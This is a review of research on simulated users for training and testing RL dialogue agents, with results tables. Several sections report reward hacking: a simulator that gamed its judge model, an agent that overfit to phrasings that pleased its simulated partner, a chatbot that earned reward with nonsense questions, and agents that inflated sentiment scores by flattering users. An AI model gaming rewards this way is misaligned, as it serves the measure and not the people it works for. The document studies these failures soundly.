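Kreyssig and colleagues compared their neural simulator, trained on recorded restaurant searches, with an agenda-based one. They trained five policies on each simulator, with different random starting points, and tested every policy in 1,000 dialogues with each simulator. The table shows average success rates after short and long training.

| Trained on | Training dialogues | Success with agenda-based simulator | Success with neural simulator |
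|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-based simulator | 1,000 | 98.4% | 42.3% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 4,000 | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural simulator | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural simulator | 4,000 | 94.0% | 96.6% |

After 4,000 dialogues, the policies trained with the agenda-based simulator were almost perfect with that simulator but failed more than half the time with the neural one. The policies trained with the neural simulator did well with both. The two groups differed by 51 points on the neural simulator and by less than 6 on the agenda-based one.

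The simulated users' behaviour may not account for all 51 points. The neural simulator writes sentences, which a rule-based parser turns into dialogue acts, whereas an agenda-based simulator can supply the acts directly. Agents trained with the agenda-based simulator may therefore have had little practice with the parser's mistakes. Their results with the neural simulator also varied widely. The best of the five agents reached 71.5%, which means the other four averaged 39%.

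Longer training raised the success rate of policies trained with the neural simulator from 95.4% to 96.6% when they were tested with that same simulator. With the agenda-based simulator, their failure rate rose from 2.7% to 6.0%, and performance declined for all five starting points. Testing with the neural simulator alone would have missed this decline, which Kreyssig and colleagues interpreted as overfitting.

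### What happened with people

Kreyssig and colleagues then recruited crowd workers to talk to four of the policies through a commercial speech recogniser. For each training simulator, they chose the policy that had done best when tested with the neural simulator and the one that had done best when tested with the agenda-based simulator. The workers held 250 dialogues with each policy and judged whether each dialogue had succeeded.

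| Trained on | Selected for its success with | Success in that test | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | Neural simulator | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Neural simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Neural simulator | 71.5% | 90.0% |
| Agenda-based simulator | Agenda-based simulator | 99.9% | 88.5% |

Both neural-trained policies did better with people than both agenda-trained ones, as the cross-simulator test had suggested, but the difference was far smaller. The two policies selected on the neural simulator were 26.5 points apart in simulation and 1.8 points apart with people. Pooling the two policies trained on each simulator gives a difference of just over 3 points. If the dialogues are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

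In each pair, the policy chosen for its success with the *other* simulator did better with people. Kreyssig and colleagues took this as further evidence of overfitting, but the differences are only 1.6 and 1.5 points, too small to establish much with 250 dialogues per policy.

The human trial was easier in that every goal was achievable, so nobody had to give up on Eritrean food, for example, and choose something else. In simulation, an agent could fail by handling such a change badly. Some of the neural simulator's difficulty may also have come from odd replies that real people wouldn't give.

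### Six simulators and six agents

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, compared six simulators for restaurant searches and bookings. Three chose the user's acts by agenda rules, and two used a network trained on recorded dialogues. One of the rule-based simulators put the acts into words with a generating network, while the other four used templates or sentences retrieved from the recordings. The sixth simulator used a single network for everything.

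The researchers trained an agent on each simulator, with the same reward and the same sentence templates. They then tested every agent with every simulator in 200 dialogues and had 100 crowd workers talk to each agent. In the table, each column is an agent, labelled by its training simulator, and each row is a test user.

| Test user | Rules, templates | Rules, retrieval | Rules, generation | Network, templates | Network, retrieval | Single network |
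|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 96.0% | 79.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Rules, retrieval | 54.0% | 90.0% | 78.5% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| Rules, generation | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 35.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Network, templates | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 73.0% |
| Network, retrieval | 92.5% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 63.0% |
| Single network | 77.0% | 82.0% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 70.5% | 77.0% |
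| Average of simulators | 82.0% | 93.5% | 88.2% | 61.6% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| People | 81.4% | 90.6% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 60.7% |

The last row shows the workers' own judgment of whether the agent solved their problem, with half a point for a partial solution. Its margins of error are between 5 and 7 points.

The agent trained on the network with templates succeeded in 99% of dialogues with its own simulator, the highest such result, but was second to last with people. The average over all six simulators predicted the human results better, correctly placing the agents trained on rules with retrieval and rules with generation at the top and the agent trained on the single network at the bottom. Leaving out the single-network agent, because it did badly everywhere, gives a correlation with the human results of 0.80 for the average and −0.76 for success with the training simulator. Five agents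 are too few to estimate either correlation well, but the difference supports Shi and colleagues' advice to use several different test simulators when a human trial isn't possible.

Testing the agents with only one simulator could easily have been misleading. On the simulator that combined a network with retrieval, the agent trained with the network-and-template simulator scored 97.5% and the agent trained with the rule-and-generation simulator scored 96.5%, but people preferred the second agent by 12 points. Like the bigram model of 2005, this test simulator was too easy to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one.

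The sizes of the differences were again unreliable. The agent trained on the network simulator with templates solved at most 35.5% of dialogues with the rule-based simulators but 78.1% with people. The agent trained on the network simulator with retrieval averaged 25 points lower than the agent trained on the rule-based simulator with templates, yet people rated the two about equally.

Shi and colleagues attributed much of the network-trained agents' weakness to a lack of practice. The agenda rules explicitly included asking whether there was "anything else", but the network-based simulators asked this less often, so agents trained on them were less prepared when real users asked. Kreyssig and colleagues had found the opposite result, with the learned simulator training the better agents. Both rule-based and learned simulators can leave out something that users do, so neither guarantees good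 practice.

The human ratings also have a weakness. Workers rated the naturalness of the agents' language between 3.59 and 4.33, although all the agents used the same templates. Shi and colleagues suggest that the workers judged the wording by how well the whole conversation had gone.

### Turning down the temperature

With role-playing simulators, researchers can change how predictable a user is without changing anything else. A language model gives each possible next word a score z and chooses the word with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two words differ in score by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. At the lower temperature, the model therefore produces nearly the same reply whenever a situation recurs.

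*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once at each of these temperatures. The reward depends on how close the company's database comes to the correct final state, so the simulated user can't award points directly. It could still help the agent by giving extra hints or convenient replies.

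The agent trained with the predictable user learned faster and earned a higher training reward than the agent trained at T = 1. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on *τ²-Bench* at intervals during training, with GPT-4.1 as the user. The first agent's score rose and then fell. On the shop tasks, it peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The score of the agent trained at T = 1 stayed stable or improved, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

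Because the agent was tested with GPT-4.1 on the same tasks throughout training, its declining score can't be explained by GPT-4.1 being a harder user than DeepSeek. A general loss of ability can't explain it either, because the score didn't decline when DeepSeek played the user on these tasks. The remaining explanation is that the agent became increasingly dependent on its training partner. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from DeepSeek, though the score curves don't identify those phrasings.

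The same caution applies to the 79.5% they report on *τ²-Bench* for their main 32-billion-parameter model, which is close to GPT-5's 80.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user when their model was tested, as it had during training, while GPT-4.1 simulated the user for GPT-5. Training at T = 1 reduces the risk of overfitting but doesn't make the two scores comparable.

### Varied users and human users

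A more varied simulator gives an agent fewer regularities to exploit, but it may not vary in the ways real people do. Even at T = 1, DeepSeek may share tendencies with GPT-4.1, since both are language models trained to be helpful assistants. If both are more patient or forthcoming than people, an agent trained with DeepSeek at either temperature can rely on that and still do well when tested with GPT-4.1.

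A simulator doesn't always need varied wording to train an agent that does well with people. Shi and colleagues attributed the success of the agent trained on rules with retrieval to the range of language it had seen, and replacing templates with retrieved sentences did raise its simulator's vocabulary from 180 words to 383. But the simulator with rules and generation had the smallest vocabulary of all, 159 words, and its agent did equally well with people.

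The most convincing simulators did not train the best agents either. Ten volunteers read dialogues between each simulator and a rule-based agent. They gave the highest overall rating, 4.74, to the simulator that combined a network with templates, and only 3.74 and 3.36 to the two that trained the most successful agents. A simulator can therefore be fluent and coherent but rarely do the things an agent needs to practise handling.

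Ai, Tetreault and Litman, in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, compared varied simulated users with realistic ones more directly, using an automated physics tutor. To make students more certain of their answers, the tutor had to learn when to tell them clearly whether they were right. One simulated student gave correct, incorrect, certain and uncertain answers as often as the 26 real students in the recordings did. A second gave relevant answers but made the four combinations of correctness and certainty equally likely. A third picked any recorded answer at random, whatever the question.

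Each of the three policies was then tested in 500 dialogues with the realistic student. With one choice of reward and state, the policy trained on the second student beat the old median for certainty in 390 dialogues, compared with 222 for the policy trained on the realistic student and 192 for the one trained on the random student. The original tutor's baseline was 250, so training on the realistic student made the policy worse even when tested with that same student. Ai and colleagues blamed the small set of recordings, which left out about a quarter of the possible states. Training on the random student didn't help because it got 90% of its answers wrong and kept leading the tutor into long corrections that were rare in the test. On a second measure, the average share of certain answers, the three policies mostly did not differ significantly. No real students took part in the test.

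Unrealistic variety can also hurt an agent, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose a simulated user silently changes its mind in 10% of dialogues, and one extra question would save each of these bookings. With the "20 minus length" reward, asking adds 2 points on average and subtracts 1 for the extra length, so the agent learns to ask. If real users change their minds in only 2% of dialogues, asking adds 0.4 points on average, a net loss of 0.6 per dialogue. If simulated users never change their minds but 10% of real users do, an agent that hasn't learned to ask loses a net 1 point per dialogue. At 30%, it would lose 5. An unnecessary question never loses more than 1 point, so it is safer to include too many changes of mind than too few. This doesn't hold for behaviour that takes over the conversation, as the random student's did.

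Basing a simulator on real users is one way to keep its variety human. *MIMESIS* draws on conversations in which people also recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Its developers identified 13 recurring behaviours in these records, such as keeping a criterion hidden, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. They then rewarded the simulator for showing these behaviours naturally, at a suitable point and without contradicting the task. Agents trained with *MIMESIS* outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine simulators that neither group had trained with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators were competitive only when tested with the simulators they had trained with. Using nine test simulators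 makes it unlikely that one model's quirks decided the *MIMESIS* result, but a weakness common to all nine would go unnoticed, as the habit of asking four questions at once did in 2005.

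## Simulated users compared with real people

Researchers have to compare simulated users with people to find weaknesses that all simulators share. Most who do this measure how closely the simulator's messages, its ratings and its effect on the agent's success match those of real users, without training an agent.

### Matching a corpus

*A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012) reviews the older measures, which mostly compare simulated dialogues with recorded ones. Some count how often each dialogue act occurs. Others compare dialogue lengths or success rates, or use perplexity to measure how well the simulator predicts what recorded users did. Act counts and success rates can match even when the dialogues differ, for example in the order of their acts. Measures of exact prediction, by contrast, penalise plausible replies that are not in the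 corpus.

A more basic objection to simulators built from recordings of one fixed system is that they can't adapt as people would when training changes the agent's policy. Pietquin and Hastie proposed inferring from the recordings what users try to maximise, then having the simulated user maximise it with any agent. The most direct way to check a simulator is to train an agent on it and test that agent with people, but this requires the human trial that the simulator was supposed to replace.

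A simulator can match real users' average behavior and still mislead. Suppose real users object to 10% of an agent's correct statements and 40% of its wrong ones. If the agent is wrong a third of the time, they object to 20% of its statements overall. A simulator that objects to 20% of statements at random has the same overall rate. But if training then produces an agent that is always wrong, real users would object to 40% of its statements, while the simulator would still object to 20%.

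*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. It measures how often users push back when the assistant challenges or endorses an opinion they have stated. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less between the two cases than real users, and tended to repeat its request instead. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. The main simulator disputed the assistant's position mostly when that position was incorrect, and it even corrected the opinion it was meant to hold. A prompt that limited its knowledge helped, but showing it examples of real users' replies didn't.

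### People in the simulator's place

Zhou and colleagues had 451 crowd workers in the United States play assigned customers in 165 airline and shop customer-service tasks from *τ-bench* and then fill in a survey. Three people did each task. The study also ran 31 language-model simulators on the same tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent.

The researchers combined their measurements in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100:

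USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The first four scores cover communication style, the way the user gives information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each averages several simple measures, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. For each measure, a Dice coefficient compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

Dice = 100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

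GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 · 30.6/64.3 = 47.6. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of turns would get about the same score, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two values. Small differences in rare behaviour can therefore lower the score a lot. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of turns and a simulator never does, the simulator scores zero.

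The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute differences in success rate across levels, weighted by the number of tasks in each. For example, if half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent might succeed on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones with the simulator, but on 80% and 50% with people. Its overall success rate is 65% with both, but the ECE is 0.10. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match those of people.

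| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
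| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The scores for people come from comparing separate groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, almost 17 points below that of people. Simulators were weakest in communication style, where none scored above 60.8.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same outcome score as people but one of the lowest indices, so a simulated customer can produce realistic success rates while behaving quite unlike a person. The index can also be a poor guide for developers who want to predict how often this agent succeeds. It ranks GPT-5.1 above GPT-4o, although GPT-4o would be the better choice for that purpose.

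### An easier customer

People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight.

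People were blunter than simulated users when the agent made mistakes. One participant repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation, while in the same task GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and moved on to another part of its request. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures are limited evidence about reactions to errors, because the measure is based on phrases such as "on second thought", whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

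The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with all four models trained specially to act as users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. A lower score isn't evidence that a simulator is realistic, because a simulator can lower an agent's score just by playing its part badly.

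### Ratings and the task reward

Simulated users also rated the agent generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Training may improve such ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares simulators' ratings with people's ratings in 909 conversations about mathematics and writing. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with people's than prompted models' ratings did.

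The reward from the database check in *τ-bench* was only weakly related to the participants' own judgments. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned the full reward. The association between reward and judged success was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants' ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether or not a conversation earned the reward.

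The participants weren't always right, since a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied even when the agent has changed the wrong order. Some of the original tasks also have faulty rewards. But neither problem explains why conversations that passed the check were no more pleasant or efficient than those that failed it.

### What role-players leave out

Zhou and colleagues didn't train an agent, so they measured a possible cause of failure in trained agents rather than the failure itself. They also relied mainly on one agent. When they replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro for five of the simulators, the ranking stayed roughly the same, but they didn't repeat the human conversations with the new agent.

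The participants had no flight to change and no money at stake, so they may have been more patient than real customers. For quality control, GPT-5 removed conversations in which it judged that a participant hadn't made a reasonable effort or had played the role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject the tersest or least cooperative people, the study would underestimate the gap between simulated and real users.

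*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) raises the same concern about role-players and instead compares simulators with real purchase outcomes. It notes that the simulated customer in *τ-bench* is told to end the conversation only once it has met its goal. A real customer can give up and leave. Not all customers resemble the mostly English-speaking participants, either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites separate work on the shop tasks, which found that simulators represented some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others.

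### Prompts and retraining

The easiest remedy is to describe human behavior in the simulator's prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional turns became rarer despite the instruction. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They tested only one prompt on one model, so others may work better.

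*AutoSim* (2026) found a similar limit in search conversations. The prompted simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the passages that real users' queries did. Changing the model's weights closed the gap, but prompting didn't. Even before that change, the simulator was better at judging relevance than at imitating users, and its judgments ranked search systems in much the same order as human assessors' did.

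In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8B on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8B then learned to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, or to end the conversation where the user had. Naous and colleagues started from a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, because this worked better than starting from one that had.

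In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks for the answer. UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, which otherwise tended to answer its own question. UserLM-8B was also much better at ending conversations at the right point, scoring 63.5 out of 100, while no prompted model scored above 15.3.

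The researchers then had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6 when GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but this is unconfirmed because no people did the same tasks. UserLM-8B conveyed somewhat less of the necessary information than GPT-4o and often added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also omit information and add requirements, but a simulator that did either too often would lower the score too.

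UserLM-8B's index of 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' study is a reason for caution. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and each of its turns contained nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers as people's turns did. The study's tasks came with long, detailed instructions, whereas UserLM-8B was trained on short summaries, so it may still be more realistic in ordinary chat. Naous and colleagues used it only to test an assistant and report no agent trained with it.

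### Simulators that gamed their judge

Researchers can also train the simulator with reinforcement learning, which requires a separate reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) had a small language model predict the next turn in everyday conversations between people. A judge model compared each prediction with what the person had said and rewarded similar meaning and complete information.

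| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the simulator became worse at predicting people, and two human annotators never preferred its replies over those of real people. It had learned to write long, accommodating messages full of needless detail, which covered the content the judge rewarded. Letting the simulator reason before answering raised the judge's score further and made the predictions much worse.

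The last method in the table also lets the model reason, but rewards the reasoning only for making the real reply more likely. A long-winded message gets no extra reward because the reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The human comparison covered only 100 examples, so the small advantage over supervised training could be due to chance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, kept the judge and gave it a different job. In their method, Turing-RL, a much larger model sees a user's earlier messages and two candidate replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

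r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A reply that the judge can't distinguish from the real one scores 4 and earns a reward of 0.5. Any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The researchers added this cap after early versions of the simulator learned to look more human to the judge than real people did. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick out the real reply. In chat, people chose the Turing-RL reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of the real reply. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 52%. A perfect simulator would score 50%, so people found the Turing-RL chat replies slightly more convincing than real ones. The researchers treat this as a success, but it may be a mild form of the exploit that the cap was meant to prevent.

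Wang, Zhang and colleagues' judge also preferred Turing-RL to a version of the likelihood method, which seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues. But that version left out the supervised part of the method's training and wasn't included in the human test, so the comparison is still open. Participants in the human test judged single replies to recorded conversations, which can't show whether the simulator would respond realistically to an agent that had changed during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report no agent trained with Turing-RL.

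### An agent trained with a calibrated simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, did train an agent. They first derived a limit on how far its expected return J can differ between real and simulated users over H turns:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i)·δ_i

Here δ_i is the average difference between the reply probabilities of real and simulated users at turn i, counting from zero, and R_max is the largest possible reward per turn. An early difference raises the limit more because it affects every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 55δ for ten turns and 210δ for twenty, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller. With a single reward at the end, as in their experiments, the limit grows only in proportion to length, by the same reasoning.

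Wang, Yuan and colleagues then trained a small Gemma model to edit documents and solve mathematics problems with a simulated user that had access to the correct answer. Simulators that relied on a prompt tended to accept wrong answers or give away the right one. To calibrate the simulator, the researchers trained it further on example conversations.

| Agent's training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
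|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse at editing than it had been before, while training with the calibrated simulator did not. The researchers describe the calibration data as human, but the example conversations came from another simulator, the much larger Qwen3-235B. The calibration therefore made one simulator more like another, and the researchers report no test of the trained agent with people. In editing, the calibrated simulator's lead over training on fixed conversations is also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

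## Open-domain agents tested with human partners

In a live trial, people chat with an agent and then rate the conversation. Many evaluations instead show judges a single reply to a fixed passage of text. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) argues that single-reply tests miss common chatbot failures, such as lacking variety and losing track of a long conversation. In 2016, Li and colleagues had judges read whole conversations, but the agent was talking to a copy of itself rather than to a person, who can object, change the subject or leave.

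### Five handcrafted rewards, rated live

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers for two live trials of their chatbots. The workers chatted with the bots in random order, for at least three turns each and longer if they wished. They then rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how well its replies followed from what the user had said), giving a total between 4 and 28.

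The first trial compared ten bots. For each reward, one bot had word-level training and the other whole-utterance training.

| Reward | Total rating, word-level training | Total rating, whole-utterance training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |

The question reward produced both the best and the worst bot. Word-level training earned more of this reward in simulation than whole-utterance training, because the bot asked one question over and over. People rated that bot 2.45 for diversity and the whole-utterance bot 4.47. The similarity reward showed a smaller reversal. Whole-utterance training raised the computed similarity more, but people preferred the word-level bot. The two methods tied in simulation on sentiment and toxicity, so repetition was the only reward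 for which the method that did better in simulation also got better ratings.

The first trial left out the supervised model from which all ten bots had started, so it can't establish that the rewards improve conversation, although Saleh and colleagues took the ratings as evidence that they do. Their second trial included that model, along with bots trained on all five rewards together.

| Agent | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Chat length |
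|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| Word-level training | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Whole-utterance training | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| Whole-utterance, levels trained separately | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 | 12.14 |

Word-level training made replies more relevant but less varied, and the drop in diversity more than accounts for the lower total. Whole-utterance training raised the total by 0.22, but only when both levels learned together. When the researchers alternated between them, the total fell well below the supervised model's. Saleh and colleagues describe joint training as the only method that improved both the rewarded properties and the overall ratings. But they give no margins of error, and 0.22 is less than 1% of the scale's range.

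They also take it as a sign of interest that people chatted longest with this bot. But in the first trial, the worst-rated bot had the longest chats, at 12.98, so chat length is a poor guide to enjoyment.

The ratings also leave out some benefits. The supervised model swore in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training on the toxicity reward cut that rate to less than a third of what it had been.

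### Rewards from real people's reactions

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, used conversations with people instead of a simulated user. They put more than 40 chatbots online for people to talk to. After removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, they had 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They trained new agents on this fixed collection, a method called offline reinforcement learning, so they could check what an agent had learned before releasing it to users.

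The reward was still a handwritten formula, but part of it measured how people had responded. The researchers computed about 30 candidate scores and kept those that were higher for replies users had upvoted. Conversation length failed this test, which is another reason to doubt it as a measure of quality. Eight scores remained:

- **The user's reaction:** positive sentiment and laughter, such as "ha" or "lol", each with a weight of 0.10.
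- **The match between user and agent:** similarity of meaning and shared words, each 0.15.
- **The agent's own behaviour:** asking questions and positive sentiment, each 0.10, and two measures of avoiding repetition, each 0.15.

The question score gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, whether or not the question made sense.

### How plain Q-learning exploited the questions

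Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the possible actions, which tends to be an overestimate. Here the actions are the 20,000 words in the vocabulary. If all the next words were equally good and the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4 too high on average, compared with 1.4 for eight actions, about the number in a typical video game.

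An agent that learns while talking to people can try an overrated word, receive a low reward and correct its estimate. Learning from logs doesn't allow this correction if no bot used the word in that situation, because the logs contain no reaction to it.

The agent trained with plain Q-learning asked questions in every turn, and all its replies reached the program's limit of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Its questions included "where did you say to me?" and "how do you work for you". *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) includes a longer transcript in which the agent gives the same malformed reply to two different user messages, on its first and third turns.

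The exploit occurred even though questions had only a tenth of the total weight in the 2020 reward and avoiding repetition had three tenths, so combining rewards didn't prevent it. There was no simulator, so simulator flaws can't explain it. The reward gave credit for nonsense questions, and the agent's value estimates were unreliable for text unlike the logs.

One remedy was to make the estimates more cautious by running the network five times, with different parts switched off at random, and using the lowest result. This raised the total rating only from 8.70 to 9.38, a difference well within the margins of error.

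### Deriving the KL penalty

The more effective remedy was a KL penalty for moving the policy π away from the supervised model p₀. With τ for the sequence of words the agent produces, Jaques and colleagues maximise

L(π) = E[r(τ)]/c − KL(π ‖ p₀)

where E is the average over sequences the policy produces, and c sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. By definition,

KL(π ‖ p₀) = E[log π(τ) − log p₀(τ)]

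The probability of a sequence is the product of its word probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Substituting this gives a separate contribution for each word a in context s:

L(π) = E Σ [r/c + log p₀(a|s) − log π(a|s)]

The first term favours words that earn a high reward. The second favours words to which the supervised model assigns high probability, so an improbable word needs a large reward to compensate. The third favours variety by penalising the policy for concentrating its probability on a few words.

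For one choice with no later consequences, the best policy can be worked out exactly. The probabilities must add up to 1, and at the maximum, moving a little probability from one word to another can't improve the objective. This requires r(a)/c + log p₀(a) − log π(a) to be the same for every word, so

π(a) = p₀(a)·exp(r(a)/c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With c = 2, the value the researchers report, an extra point of reward makes a word e^0.5 = 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. Suppose the supervised model gives a nonsensical continuation a probability of one in a million, and its reward is four points higher than that of every alternative. The penalised policy uses it about seven times in a million. A policy that maximises reward alone uses it every time.

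Jaques and colleagues tried the penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with a variant called Ψ-learning, whose target is

Ψ(s,a) = r/c + log p₀(a|s) + γ·log Σ exp Ψ(s′,a′)

The sum over next words replaces the maximum. Each Ψ already contains log p₀, so the sum weights every next word by its probability under the supervised model. If the estimate for a one-in-a-million word is 4 too high, the word's contribution is multiplied by 55 but stays tiny.

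### Better than plain Q-learning, worse than the starting model

In the final test, 80 crowd workers chatted with the bots for at least six turns and gave five ratings, including one for empathy. The ratings could total from 5 to 35. The last column combines the users' measured reactions, in standard deviations from the average.

| Agent | Diversity | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
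| Supervised model | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 3.22 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 |
| Plain Q-learning, cautious estimates | 1.60 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.12 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |

Batch-constrained Q-learning, an existing offline method, samples candidate words from the supervised model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The penalised agents did significantly better than this method and both versions of plain Q-learning. But the best penalised agent still scored 3.85 points below the supervised model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With 40 raters per bot, the margins of error here are between 1 and 2 points, which suggests that Saleh and colleagues' gain of 0.22 is weak evidence of an improvement.

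Ψ-learning scored best on sentiment, laughter and the other measured reactions, but its total rating from users was almost 5 points below the supervised model's. The 2019 experiments suggest a reason. Penalised agents became polite and cheerful. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying how happy it was that the user was not alone, and the user thanked it. A user's friendly answer to a compliment raises the reward even if the conversation has made no progress.

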